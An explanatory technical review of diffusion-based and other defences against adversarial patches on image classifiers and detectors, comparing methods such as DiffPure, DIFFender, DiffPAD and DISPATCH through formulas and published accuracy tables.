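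Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) designed *PatchBlock* for edge devices, the small computers that run models inside cars, cameras and robots. PatchBlock divides the image into overlapping chunks, typically 50 pixels wide, and calculates the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours, a measure of how well the pixel values in one predict those in the other. Chunks that overlap a patch tend to have unusually high values. An isolation forest then picks out the most unusual 1% or so. This algorithm splits the data repeatedly and flags as outliers the items that end up alone after only a few splits.

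PatchBlock simplifies these chunks instead of blanking them. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a grid of numbers into a sum of simple patterns, and keeps enough of the strongest patterns to retain 85% to 90% of the information. Fine noise loses detail because it takes many patterns to describe. But straight vertical stripes would stay intact, because their rows are identical and a single pattern describes them completely.

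On 1,000 ImageNet images with the original adversarial patch, PatchBlock raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 53.9% for local gradients smoothing. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 0% to 77.9%. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, a person detector's score rose from 14.3% to 92.9%. The defence runs on the device's main processor while the model uses the graphics processor. It took about 0.07 seconds per classified image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on the smallest device, where the classifiers took about 0.1 seconds or less. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers may reduce the defence's robustness, but they report no tests against such attackers.

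*Detect and Suppress* (2026) applies a similar idea inside vision-language-action models, which control robots. The defence modifies the model's internal representations while the model runs, and leaves the camera image and the model's weights unchanged.

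## How generative reconstruction removes a patch

Blacking out the patch leaves a hole in the picture, and if the patch covered part of the object, the model has less information for recognising it. Reconstruction fills the hole with content that fits the rest of the scene. Most recent methods do this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step, and use the same generator to find the patch.

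### Jedi

Filling the hole does not require a diffusion model. Tarchoun and colleagues introduced Jedi in 2023, and as Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) explain in *DISPATCH*, it looks for peaks in the image's entropy and repaints those areas with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it from the compressed form. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in an area are:

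H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of pixels with brightness k. An area of a single shade has an entropy of 0. Half black and half white gives 1 bit, and 256 equally common shades give 8 bits. Optimised patches tend to score high, but a patch in two flat colours can't exceed 1 bit, however effective it is.

When Kang and colleagues attacked Jedi adaptively on Inception-v3, accuracy was 67.6% under AdvP and 20.3% under LaVAN. They suspect the autoencoder learned a particular style of image and did not generalise. Their example pictures also show Jedi failing to locate some patches, so the repainting may not be the only problem.

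### How a diffusion model works

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to ordinary pictures and teach a network to predict the noise. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, write the noisy image as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. Brightness usually runs from −1 to 1. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 that receives noise of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1.

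Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image in a single step:

x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t) ) / √ᾱ_t

where ε_θ(x_t) is the network's prediction of the noise. If the network predicts −0.5 exactly, the pixel returns to 0.5. If it predicts −0.4, the estimate is 0.425. The same error matters far more when the image is noisier. At ᾱ_t = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the estimate by about 1, half of the whole brightness range.

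A one-step estimate from a very noisy image is unreliable. It also looks blurred, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy image and the network's best single estimate lies somewhere between them. To get a sharp picture, the generator makes an estimate, adds back slightly less noise than before, and repeats until no noise is left. This process produces a new picture if it starts from pure noise, or one that resembles the original if it starts from a partly noisy photograph.

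### DiffPure

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses this second property in a defence called DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to the whole image, up to a chosen noise ratio t* between 0 and 1. It then runs the denoising process to recover a clean picture, without ever looking for a patch.

The method rests on two theorems. The first proves that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, so enough noise will hide an attack. The second limits how far the purified image can be from the true one:

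‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. The terms with γ represent the harm from adding noise, which grows as the process erases more of the scene. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the image is unchanged, so this theorem leaves out the benefit of purification, which is all the first theorem shows. Nie and colleagues found the best compromise by experiment, using a ratio of 0.15 on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 classifier there kept 40.9% accuracy against an adaptive attacker who could shift each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

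A patch makes that compromise impossible, because it has as much contrast as the scene around it. With the standard noise schedule, a ratio of 0.15 reduces the image's contrast to 89% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. A shift of 4 steps out of 255 then works out to be about 17 times smaller than the noise, but the change when a patch turns a black pixel white is almost four times larger than the noise. Hiding that change as thoroughly as the faint shift would take a ratio of about 0.83, which would leave the whole image with only 3% of its contrast.

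Examples from Kang and colleagues show the same thing. The patch remained after denoising at ratios of 0.15 and 0.5, and the overall structure of the scene was lost at 0.7 and 0.9.

DiffPure can still defeat a patch if the attacker did not account for it. Fu and colleagues tested it with a ConvNeXt classifier and measured 74.3% accuracy under AdvP and 74.5% under LaVAN, close to the 76.4% they measured with DiffPure on clean images. JPEG compression did about as well, with 74.9% and 73.9%. When Kang and colleagues used BPDA to adapt the attack to DiffPure, accuracy on Inception-v3 was 10.5% and 15.2%. The two tests used different classifiers and images, so the size of the drop is only approximate. Even so, DiffPure, like spatial smoothing, seems to disrupt fragile patterns without removing the patch.

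Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, report milder results on 32 × 32-pixel images. They placed a 7 × 7 patch in the centre of each image and computed a white-box attack for each defence. DiffPure raised accuracy from 10.7% to 69.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 13.7% to 46.3% on a traffic-sign dataset. They attribute the smaller gain on traffic signs to the signs depending more on clear outlines.

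Nan and colleagues' own purifier, NAPPure, treats a patch as replacing pixels rather than adding noise to them. It searches for a clean image and a patch that together reproduce the attacked image, favouring probable images and small patches. It scored 76.8% on CIFAR-10 and 74.2% on traffic signs, but it had an advantage in this comparison because they had configured it for patches beforehand. A version configured for four kinds of attack scored 76.4% and 57.2%, still ahead of DiffPure on both datasets.

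Randomness accounts for much of DiffPure's success against faint adversarial noise. The denoising process normally adds a little fresh noise at every step, so an attacker can't predict the exact output. When Nie and colleagues replaced this process with a deterministic one on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

### DIFFender

Kang and colleagues used DiffPure's failure on patches to locate them. At a noise ratio of about 0.5, repeated denoising produced much the same scene each time but different results inside the patch. They call this Adversarial Anomaly Perception. They suggest this may happen because an optimised pattern is far more complex than anything in the generator's training pictures, while an ordinary sticker is out of place in the scene. The direct evidence for this explanation is a set of example images.

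Their defence, DIFFender, uses Stable Diffusion, a generator that follows a written description (a prompt). It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the attacked image at a ratio of 0.5.
2. Make two one-step estimates of the clean image, one with a prompt such as "adversarial" and the other with an empty prompt.
3. Subtract one estimate from the other. Do this three times in all and average the differences.
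4. Mark every position where the average exceeds a threshold. Smooth the resulting mask and dilate it, which means expanding it outwards.
5. Give the mask and the image to Stable Diffusion, which inpaints the marked region using a second prompt, such as "clean".

The extended version of the work, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), describes the third step in more detail. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed, multi-channel form of the image, and DIFFender sums the absolute differences over those channels.

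Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in each run. Suppose the differences over three runs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 at a background position and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 at a patch position, and the threshold is 0.3. The second run alone would mark both positions, but the averages, 0.2 and 0.6, mark only the patch.

One-step estimates are good enough for locating the patch because DIFFender uses only the differences between them. For inpainting, it runs the full sequence of denoising steps. The inpainting network has five extra input channels to take in the mask, so it can base the new content on the pixels outside the mask. Dilating the mask helps because any strip of patch left outside it would become part of the context for the new content.

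The prompts need not consist of real words. Stable Diffusion converts each word to a vector of numbers, and Kang and colleagues replaced the words in each prompt with 16 vectors that they could adjust directly. They tuned these on eight images attacked with AdvP by minimising the sum of three losses:

L = −Σ M_i log M̂_i + |x_r − x| + d(x_r, x)

M is the true patch mask, M̂ the estimated one, x the clean image and x_r the restored one. The first loss penalises patch pixels that the estimated mask misses. The second compares the restored image with the clean one pixel by pixel, and the third compares the features a classifier computes from each.

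As written, the first loss leaves out background pixels, so a mask over the whole image would score perfectly. The second loss discourages this, because repainting everything would change the picture. In the tests, removing the first loss lowered accuracy against AdvP by 12 points, while removing either of the others lowered it by about one point.

Tuning helped much more than the wording of the prompt. Against AdvP, accuracy was 76.4% with empty prompts, 77.9% with the prompts "adversarial" and "clean", and 88.3% with the tuned vectors. The word "adversarial" therefore seems to give the generator little information about where the patch is.

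Wei and colleagues also adapted DIFFender to infrared cameras. Because infrared pictures make up only a small part of Stable Diffusion's training data, the researchers used ten of them to learn an extra vector for the infrared style. They also added losses for even temperature and sharp edges. On 128 pictures of pedestrians, this version cut the success rate of one infrared patch attack on the YOLOv3 detector from 84.4% to 14.8%, whereas spatial smoothing left it at 83.6%. However, the infrared version of DIFFender made the detector miss 7% of pedestrians in unattacked pictures, compared with 0.8% for smoothing. The comparison does not include an adaptive attack.

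### DiffPAD

In DiffPAD, Fu and colleagues use an existing diffusion model without prompts or tuning, and find the patch from a single restored image. They first shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height, so that each pixel of the small version summarises 16 pixels of the original. The diffusion model then enlarges it. A formula corrects each of the model's one-step estimates so that shrinking the estimate would give back the small image.

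The model restores ordinary parts of the scene almost to their original form because it has learned what such scenes look like in detail. It does not restore a patch's fine pattern, so the largest differences between the restored image and the input should be inside the patch.

DiffPAD next has to work out how large the patch is. Fu and colleagues extend the second DiffPure theorem to a patch with |M| pixels:

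‖x̂ − x_adv‖ ≤ 2c|M| + γ · C₁ + √(e^γ − 1) · C₂

where x̂ is the restored image, c limits how strongly the patch changes the picture and γ is the total amount of noise. The right-hand side grows in a straight line with the patch's area, which suggests using the restoration error to estimate that area.

The theorem cannot justify the estimate by itself, because an upper limit may be far above the actual error. With the usual noise schedule, γ is about 10, so the last term alone exceeds 95,000 for a 256 × 256 colour image. The maximum distance between two such images is only about 890 on the same scale.

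The better evidence is experimental. Fu and colleagues made AdvP and LaVAN patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, and searched for the threshold that gave the correct area in each picture. Plotted against the restoration error, these thresholds lay close to a straight line, and a search for the best settings gave

τ = 0.066 · E + 14.90

where E is the mean squared error between the restored image and the input. If E is 150, the threshold τ is 24.8. DiffPAD counts the pixels that changed by more than this, and the count is the estimated area. A count of 3,249 would mean a square 57 pixels wide. If E is below 62, DiffPAD treats the image as unattacked.

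DiffPAD then slides a window of the estimated size over the image and, at each position, counts the pixels that changed by more than a lower, fixed threshold of 9. The position with the highest count becomes the mask. The mask's average intersection over union with the true patch was between 80% and 87% in every test. For a patch 57 pixels wide, 85% would mean that a window of the right size was about five pixels too far to one side and left 8% of the patch uncovered. The method assumes one patch that fits inside a square.

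The same diffusion model fills the masked area of the original, full-size image. Let K be 1 on the pixels to keep and 0 in the mask. At each step DiffPAD corrects the one-step estimate x̂₀ with

x̃₀ = ( K ⊙ x_adv + η_t · x̂₀ ) / ( K + η_t )

where η_t = ᾱ_t σ² / (1 − ᾱ_t) and σ = 0.001. Inside the mask K is 0, so η_t cancels and the model's estimate stands. Outside it, η_t is tiny (one millionth when ᾱ_t is 0.5), so the original pixel replaces the estimate almost completely. The generated area therefore develops step by step alongside the real surroundings, which helps the two fit together. Calling the solution "closed-form" means that this formula gives the correction directly, without a search.

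### DiffPAD's results

Fu and colleagues tested DiffPAD on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ConvNeXt, against attackers who ignored the defences.

| Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 77.1 |
| JPEG compression | 77.3 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| DiffPure | 76.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Jedi | 82.2 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
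| Segment and Complete | 80.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 80.4 |

Spatial smoothing was not among the baselines. JPEG compression is the closest substitute, and DiffPAD beats it by about eight points under the two stronger attacks. DiffPAD's lead over Jedi is two points or less, which is small for a sample of this size. Results were similar with a second classifier, Swin-V2, where DiffPAD scored 82.1% under AdvP and 81.4% under LaVAN.

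Against adaptive BPDA attacks on Inception-v3, DiffPAD kept 90.0% accuracy under AdvP and 88.3% under LaVAN. Fu and colleagues compare this with 88.3% and 71.9% for DIFFender, but they ran only DiffPAD themselves, on their own selection of 512 images. They copied the other defences' scores from Kang and colleagues, leaving out the row for spatial smoothing.

BPDA may also be a weak test here. The generator produces the output inside the mask, so the attacker can learn little about how to change the patch from the gradients that BPDA passes straight back.

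An ablation shows how much each part contributes against unaware attackers. The figures are again accuracy in per cent.

| Version | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and restore the whole image | 70.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| Find and mask the patch, no inpainting | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Full DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

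Shrinking and restoring the whole image recovers most of the lost accuracy without locating the patch. Like a median filter, it disrupts the patch's pattern but also removes some detail throughout the image. Limiting the treatment to the patch adds 8 to 11 points of accuracy. Inpainting adds at most two more, and in one case accuracy was slightly higher without it.

Inpainting improves the look of the picture much more. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close a picture is to the original, in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. For AdvP on ConvNeXt, DiffPAD raised PSNR from 21.3 to 26.4, cutting the mean squared error to less than a third. Segment and Complete lowered it to 19.6, because the black square it puts over the patch differs from the hidden scene even more than the patch did. Yet ConvNeXt classified nearly as many images correctly with Segment and Complete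 as with DiffPAD, so closeness to the original is a poor guide to accuracy.

### DISPATCH

DISPATCH, which Ma and colleagues designed for object detectors, reverses the usual order by regenerating the whole image before looking for the patch. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 × 32 cells. An inpainting diffusion model regenerates the white cells using the black ones as context, then the black cells using the white ones.

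Regeneration can damage real objects, so the regenerated image is not good enough to use directly. A second stage, called rectification, measures how much each pixel's colour has changed and smooths the resulting map. It then sorts the pixels into two groups by k-means clustering, which chooses two average values and assigns each pixel to the nearer one. Pixels in the high-change group take their regenerated values, and all others keep their original ones.

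Clustering removes the need for a threshold, but it always produces two groups, so DISPATCH replaces some pixels even when the image contains no patch. The replacements usually resemble the original pixels. mAP on clean images over three detectors was 95.1% with the defence and 93.9% without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that regeneration makes the images more like those in COCO, the dataset used to train both the generator and the detectors.

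A large patch covers many cells of the checkerboard, so when the generator fills one cell, much of the nearby context is still patch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that patch-like patterns may remain visible in the output, but found that they no longer fooled the detector. In such cases DISPATCH works more like a filter than like inpainting, since it changes the attacker's pattern without recovering the scene behind it.

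The grid cells can be too large or too small. With a 16 × 16 grid, a cell can hide an entire small object, which the generator may then leave out. With a 64 × 64 grid, the cells give the generator too little context, and mAP for YOLOv3 under one attack dropped from 90.3% to 74.7%. Increasing the number of denoising steps from the default of five to 50 did not help, giving 90.1% compared with 90.3%.

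The main test used 288 pictures from the INRIA-Person collection and three attacks that hide people from detectors. These were the patch by Thys and colleagues, a more natural-looking patch, and a texture that covers clothing. The results under attack in the table are averages over the three attacks and three detectors. Average recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, averaged over several levels of required overlap.

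| Defence | mAP (%) | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 62.7 |
| Segment and Complete | 70.1 | 61.0 |
| NutNet | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Jedi | 83.4 | 63.7 |
| PAD | 87.2 | 68.1 |
| DISPATCH | 89.3 | 66.7 |

DISPATCH has the highest mAP, but PAD, which uses no image generator, finds slightly more of the people. The comparison again did not include spatial smoothing.

Ma and colleagues also tested patches that create false objects, using 873 photographs of printed patches from APRICOT. When any false object counted as a successful attack, DISPATCH cut the success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%, almost the same as NutNet's 25.0%. When only the attacker's chosen object counted, the rate fell from 8.2% to 1.3%.

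A further physical test used 600 video frames of a person with a printed 12-inch patch attached. Here an attack succeeded if the detector failed to find the person with at least 90% confidence. Against YOLOv3, the success rate fell from 80–100% to 17–26%, depending on the lighting. PAD did better outdoors in shadow, where the rate was 21% compared with 26%, but left rates of about 40% in the other two conditions.

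The adaptive attack added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards a patch for looking the same after regeneration, which should keep it out of the high-change group. As this term gained weight, DISPATCH marked less of the patch, but the patch also became less effective against the undefended detector, whose mAP rose from 49.8% to as much as 85.7%. With DISPATCH, mAP stayed above 90% throughout. Changes that helped the patch look the same after regeneration usually made it less effective against the detector, and vice versa.

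This attack is weaker than a fully adaptive one. The first term of its loss measures whether the patch fools the unprotected detector, and no term measures whether the detector fails on the image DISPATCH produces. An attacker who optimised for that failure directly could let DISPATCH regenerate the patch, as long as the surviving pattern still fooled the detector.

### Diffbias

DIFFender compares estimates at a single noise level, while *Diffbias* (2026) follows the generator's predictions over several denoising steps. It assumes that a patch makes these predictions deviate in ways that clean content does not.

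The defence selects the most informative steps and gives each region an anomaly score, called an energy, with a "kinetic" and a "potential" part. It also checks whether the deviations are consistent from step to step, which helps separate a patch from random background variation. The same diffusion model then repaints the region identified as a patch. The tests used INRIA, COCO and APRICOT and covered digital and physical attacks on object detectors. *Diffbias* reports better detection than earlier defences, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

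## Why spatial smoothing scores lower than reconstruction

Kang and colleagues tested DIFFender and spatial smoothing on the same images, under the same attacks, and presented the results at the ECCV conference in 2024. Wei and colleagues, largely the same group, published an extended version in a journal in August 2025. In the most one-sided test, DIFFender scored 94.5% and smoothing 2.3%. The two defences differ in several ways, and other results in the same tables help to separate the effects of those differences.

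### Results on the same images

The classifier tests used 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended models had classified correctly, patches covering 5% of the image and 100 attack iterations. The attacker planned for the defence under AdvP and LaVAN but not under GDPA or RHDE. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on Inception-v3:

| Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
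| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| JPEG compression | 48.8 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 13.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 72.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 57.8 | 16.4 |
| Digital watermarking | 87.1 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 62.5 | 28.5 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 87.9 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| Feature norm clipping | 91.0 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 46.5 |
| DiffPure | 65.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Segment and Complete | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
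| Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 74.6 | 47.7 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Feature norm clipping leaves the image alone and instead limits how strongly any part of it can activate the classifier's internal features. The same tests on Swin-S gave these results:

| Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 78.1 | 51.6 |
| JPEG compression | 85.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 77.0 | 38.7 |
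| Spatial smoothing | 86.3 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 68.8 | 34.8 |
| Digital watermarking | 88.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 77.3 | 66.0 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 89.8 | 65.6 | 59.8 | 82.0 | 69.1 |
| Feature norm clipping | 91.8 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 77.0 | 63.7 |
| DiffPure | 74.6 | 18.4 | 26.2 | 77.7 | 62.3 |
| Segment and Complete | 93.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 54.9 |
| Jedi | 93.4 | 89.1 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 67.6 |
| DIFFender | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 70.3 |

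Under AdvP, Inception-v3 correctly classified six of the 512 images with smoothing and 452 with DIFFender. Another test, which did not include smoothing, used printed patches on ten kinds of everyday object, filmed from several angles and distances. Accuracy was 29% to 42% with no defence, 58% to 66% with Jedi and 74% to 81% with DIFFender.

The usual explanation for the gap between smoothing and reconstruction combines five claims:

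1. Smoothing leaves the patch in the image.
2. Smoothing damages the rest of the image.
3. An attacker can design a patch that still works after smoothing.
4. A defence that locates the patch can remove the attacker's pixels.
5. Repainting restores information that the patch covered.

All five have some support, but repainting accounts for only a small part of the largest gaps.

### The patch stays in the image

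A median filter with a small window recovers almost none of the scene behind a patch covering 5% of the image, but it can still weaken the attack by disrupting the patch's pattern. This restored about 80% of the accuracy lost to LaVAN attackers who didn't account for the filter. Leaving the patch in place should reduce accuracy most when the patch has no fine pattern to disrupt.

The infrared tests by Wei and colleagues nearly isolate that case. They attacked two object detectors on 128 pictures of pedestrians, using patches that were not designed to get past any defence. The AIP attack uses the almost uniformly grey heat-insulating shapes described earlier, while UAP patches also have to work in visible light. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the clean rows give the share of pedestrians the detector missed in unattacked pictures.

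| Detector and test | None | JPEG compression | Spatial smoothing | Total variation minimisation | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, clean | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| YOLOv3, AIP | 84.4 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 14.8 |
| YOLOv3, UAP | 89.1 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 50.0 | 10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, clean | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, AIP | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 47.7 | 17.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, UAP | 78.1 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 47.7 | 19.5 |

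Each picture counts for 0.8 points, so smoothing reduced successful AIP attacks by one on each detector. It also caused only one missed pedestrian per detector in the unattacked pictures. Smoothing failed because the filter had very little to break up; neither image damage nor an attacker's planning can explain the result.

Total variation minimisation, which rebuilds a picture with as little difference between neighbouring pixels as possible, did better than the median filter against both attacks. But both detectors missed more pedestrians in unattacked pictures with total variation minimisation than with DIFFender.

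### Damage to the rest of the image

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 27.3 points on Inception-v3 and by 13.7 on Swin-S. This loss cannot explain smoothing's score of 1.2% under AdvP, because the undefended Inception-v3 already gets every attacked image wrong, so there are no correct answers for smoothing to turn into errors.

Under GDPA and RHDE, however, smoothing scores lower than no defence. Each gap between smoothing and DIFFender is therefore the amount by which smoothing lowers the undefended score plus the amount by which DIFFender raises it. The figures are in percentage points.

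| Classifier and attack | Gap between DIFFender and smoothing | Harm done by smoothing | Help from DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, GDPA | 17.2 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Inception-v3, RHDE | 37.1 | 23.4 | 13.7 |
| Swin-S, GDPA | 13.6 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| Swin-S, RHDE | 35.5 | 16.8 | 18.7 |

Switching the filter off would close between 41% and 68% of these gaps.

The filter does more harm to images with an RHDE sticker than its effect on clean images would suggest. On clean images, it lowers the number Inception-v3 classifies correctly by 27.3%. The same proportional drop would lower accuracy under RHDE from 39.8% to about 29%, but the actual accuracy is 16.4%. For Swin-S, the expected accuracy is about 45% and the actual accuracy is 34.8%. A sticker hides part of the object, which probably makes the classifier more sensitive to the loss of detail elsewhere.

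The damage is worst in face recognition. Wei and colleagues tested the FaceNet model on a standard set of face photographs, using the version of DIFFender they had tuned for ImageNet.

| Defence | Clean | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 56.3 | 42.8 |
| JPEG compression | 44.1 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Spatial smoothing | 19.9 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Digital watermarking | 37.1 | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 60.9 | 71.9 | 53.5 |
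| Feature norm clipping | 100.0 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| Segment and Complete | 100.0 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| Jedi | 100.0 | 74.2 | 43.9 |
| DIFFender | 100.0 | 81.1 | 60.7 |

With smoothing, FaceNet fails on four out of five faces even without an attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that face recognition relies on small local features, which whole-image processing disturbs. Local gradients smoothing also damages clean faces, but it scores higher under the GDPA attack than without one. The method measures brightness changes relative to the sharpest one in the image, so a high-contrast patch may make the eyes and mouth seem smooth enough for the method to leave them unchanged.

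Some of this loss in accuracy may come from how Wei and colleagues set up the filter. They cite "Feature Squeezing" for it but do not state the window size, which Nicolae and colleagues' toolbox lets the user choose. The loss is four times that in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, where a 3 × 3 median filter lowered the same classifier's clean accuracy by only about 7% in relative terms. Testing only images that the classifier already gets right makes any filter look somewhat worse, because the test cannot count mistakes the filter corrects, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

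Wei and colleagues also report distorted colours in the smoothed pictures. A small smoothing window applied to each colour channel separately should seldom change colours visibly. A larger window, or an error that mixed the channels, could explain both the distorted colours and the lost accuracy. Their JPEG compression also seems unusually strong, since Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images was 48.8% with it.

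A gentler filter would therefore probably have scored better on clean images and under GDPA and RHDE, but it would not have closed the gap under the adaptive attacks. In the BPDA test from *Local Gradients Smoothing*, accuracy with a median filter was at most 25% against a LaVAN patch covering 2% of the image. That is at least 47 points below DIFFender's score here, which was measured against a larger patch.

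### The attacker plans for the filter

Wei and colleagues ran only versions of AdvP and LaVAN adapted to the defence, so their tables cannot show how much that adaptation contributes to smoothing's lower scores. Results for JPEG compression give indirect evidence. On Inception-v3, it scored 0.4% under adaptive AdvP and 15.2% under adaptive LaVAN, almost the same as smoothing. Fu and colleagues tested JPEG compression against attacks that were not adapted to it, and on ConvNeXt under AdvP it scored 7.4 points below their reconstruction method, DiffPAD. Under adaptive AdvP on Inception-v3, the published scores for the two differed by 89.6 points.

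The two scores also come from different images. According to the *Supplementary Materials for DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DiffPAD's adaptive score comes from 512 of the 1,000 images in the first test, while the score for JPEG compression comes from images selected by Kang and colleagues. Differences in images and classifiers are unlikely to explain why the gap grew from 7 points to 90.

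The median filter also scored much lower when the attacker adapted to it. With Inception-v3, it kept about 60% accuracy against LaVAN patches covering 4% of the image when the attacker did not account for the filter. In the DIFFender comparison, with 5% patches and an adaptive attacker, it kept 14.8%. Most of the gap between smoothing and reconstruction under AdvP and LaVAN therefore seems to arise because the attacker planned for the defence. Against an unaware attacker with a noisy patch, a simple filter may come within ten percentage points of reconstruction.

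Fu and colleagues suggest that attackers can approximate gradients more easily for a defence that slightly changes the whole image than for one that drastically changes one region. This helps explain why adaptive attacks defeat smoothing so completely. It also means the same type of attack may be a weaker test of reconstruction.

### Finding the patch and repainting it

Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender with repainting switched off, setting every pixel in the located region to zero instead. This result and those for other defences show what locating the patch and repainting it each contribute. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent on Inception-v3.

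| Defence | Locates the patch | Generates new content | AdvP | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial smoothing | No | No | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| DiffPure | No | Yes, everywhere | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Segment and Complete | Yes | No | 84.2 | 65.2 |
| DIFFender without repainting | Yes | No | 84.0 | 66.8 |
| DIFFender | Yes | Yes, in the located region | 88.3 | 71.9 |

Generating new content without locating the patch helps little. DiffPure scores 9.3 points more than smoothing under AdvP and 0.4 more under LaVAN, and its clean accuracy is lower on both classifiers. DIFFender locates the patch, and even without repainting it scores 82.8 points more than smoothing under AdvP and 52.0 more under LaVAN. The next table divides the gap between smoothing and the full DIFFender, in percentage points, in the same way for every test.

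| Classifier and test | Total gap | From locating and blanking | From repainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, clean | 18.7 | 13.6 | 5.1 |
| Inception-v3, AdvP | 87.1 | 82.8 | 4.3 |
| Inception-v3, LaVAN | 57.1 | 52.0 | 5.1 |
| Inception-v3, GDPA | 17.2 | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| Inception-v3, RHDE | 37.1 | 31.6 | 5.5 |
| Swin-S, clean | 7.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Swin-S, AdvP | 92.2 | 89.9 | 2.3 |
| Swin-S, LaVAN | 80.4 | 76.3 | 4.1 |
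| Swin-S, GDPA | 13.6 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Swin-S, RHDE | 35.5 | 34.3 | 1.2 |

Under the two adaptive attacks, 91% to 98% of the gap remains when DIFFender blanks the patch region without restoring it. Part of that remaining gap comes from no longer filtering the whole image, as the results on clean images show. But under AdvP the undefended classifiers get almost nothing right, so nearly all of the benefit there must come from removing the patch.

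DIFFender still uses its image generator to find the patch when repainting is off, so these figures do not show that the generator is unnecessary. Segment and Complete, which has no generator, does about as well as blanking alone under AdvP and comes within three points of it under LaVAN. But under RHDE it scores 7.0 points lower on Inception-v3 and 14.2 lower on Swin-S, barely better than no defence. Its segmenter was trained on optimised patches, and an ordinary cartoon sticker probably looks too different from them for it to detect. Against stickers, the generator seems more useful for finding the patch than for repainting it.

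Jedi repaints but does not reliably find the patch. On Swin-S it scores 89.1% under AdvP but 12.1% under LaVAN. Ma and colleagues describe its autoencoder as repainting the image, while *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the autoencoder as completing the outline of the patch before a separate inpainting step. Wei and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder fails on unfamiliar patches. If the survey is right, such a failure would leave parts of the patch outside the mask, and repainting inside the mask would not remove them.

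Feature norm clipping is an exception to the pattern. It scores 61.3% under AdvP on Inception-v3 without finding or removing the patch, so a defence can evidently also work by limiting the influence of the attacker's pixels. But it scores only 6.3% on Swin-S, and Wei and colleagues think this is because it was designed for convolutional networks.

### What repainting restores

Repainting improves accuracy in all ten comparisons, so the benefit is probably real, even though some of the individual differences could be due to chance. On Swin-S under RHDE, the improvement is six images.

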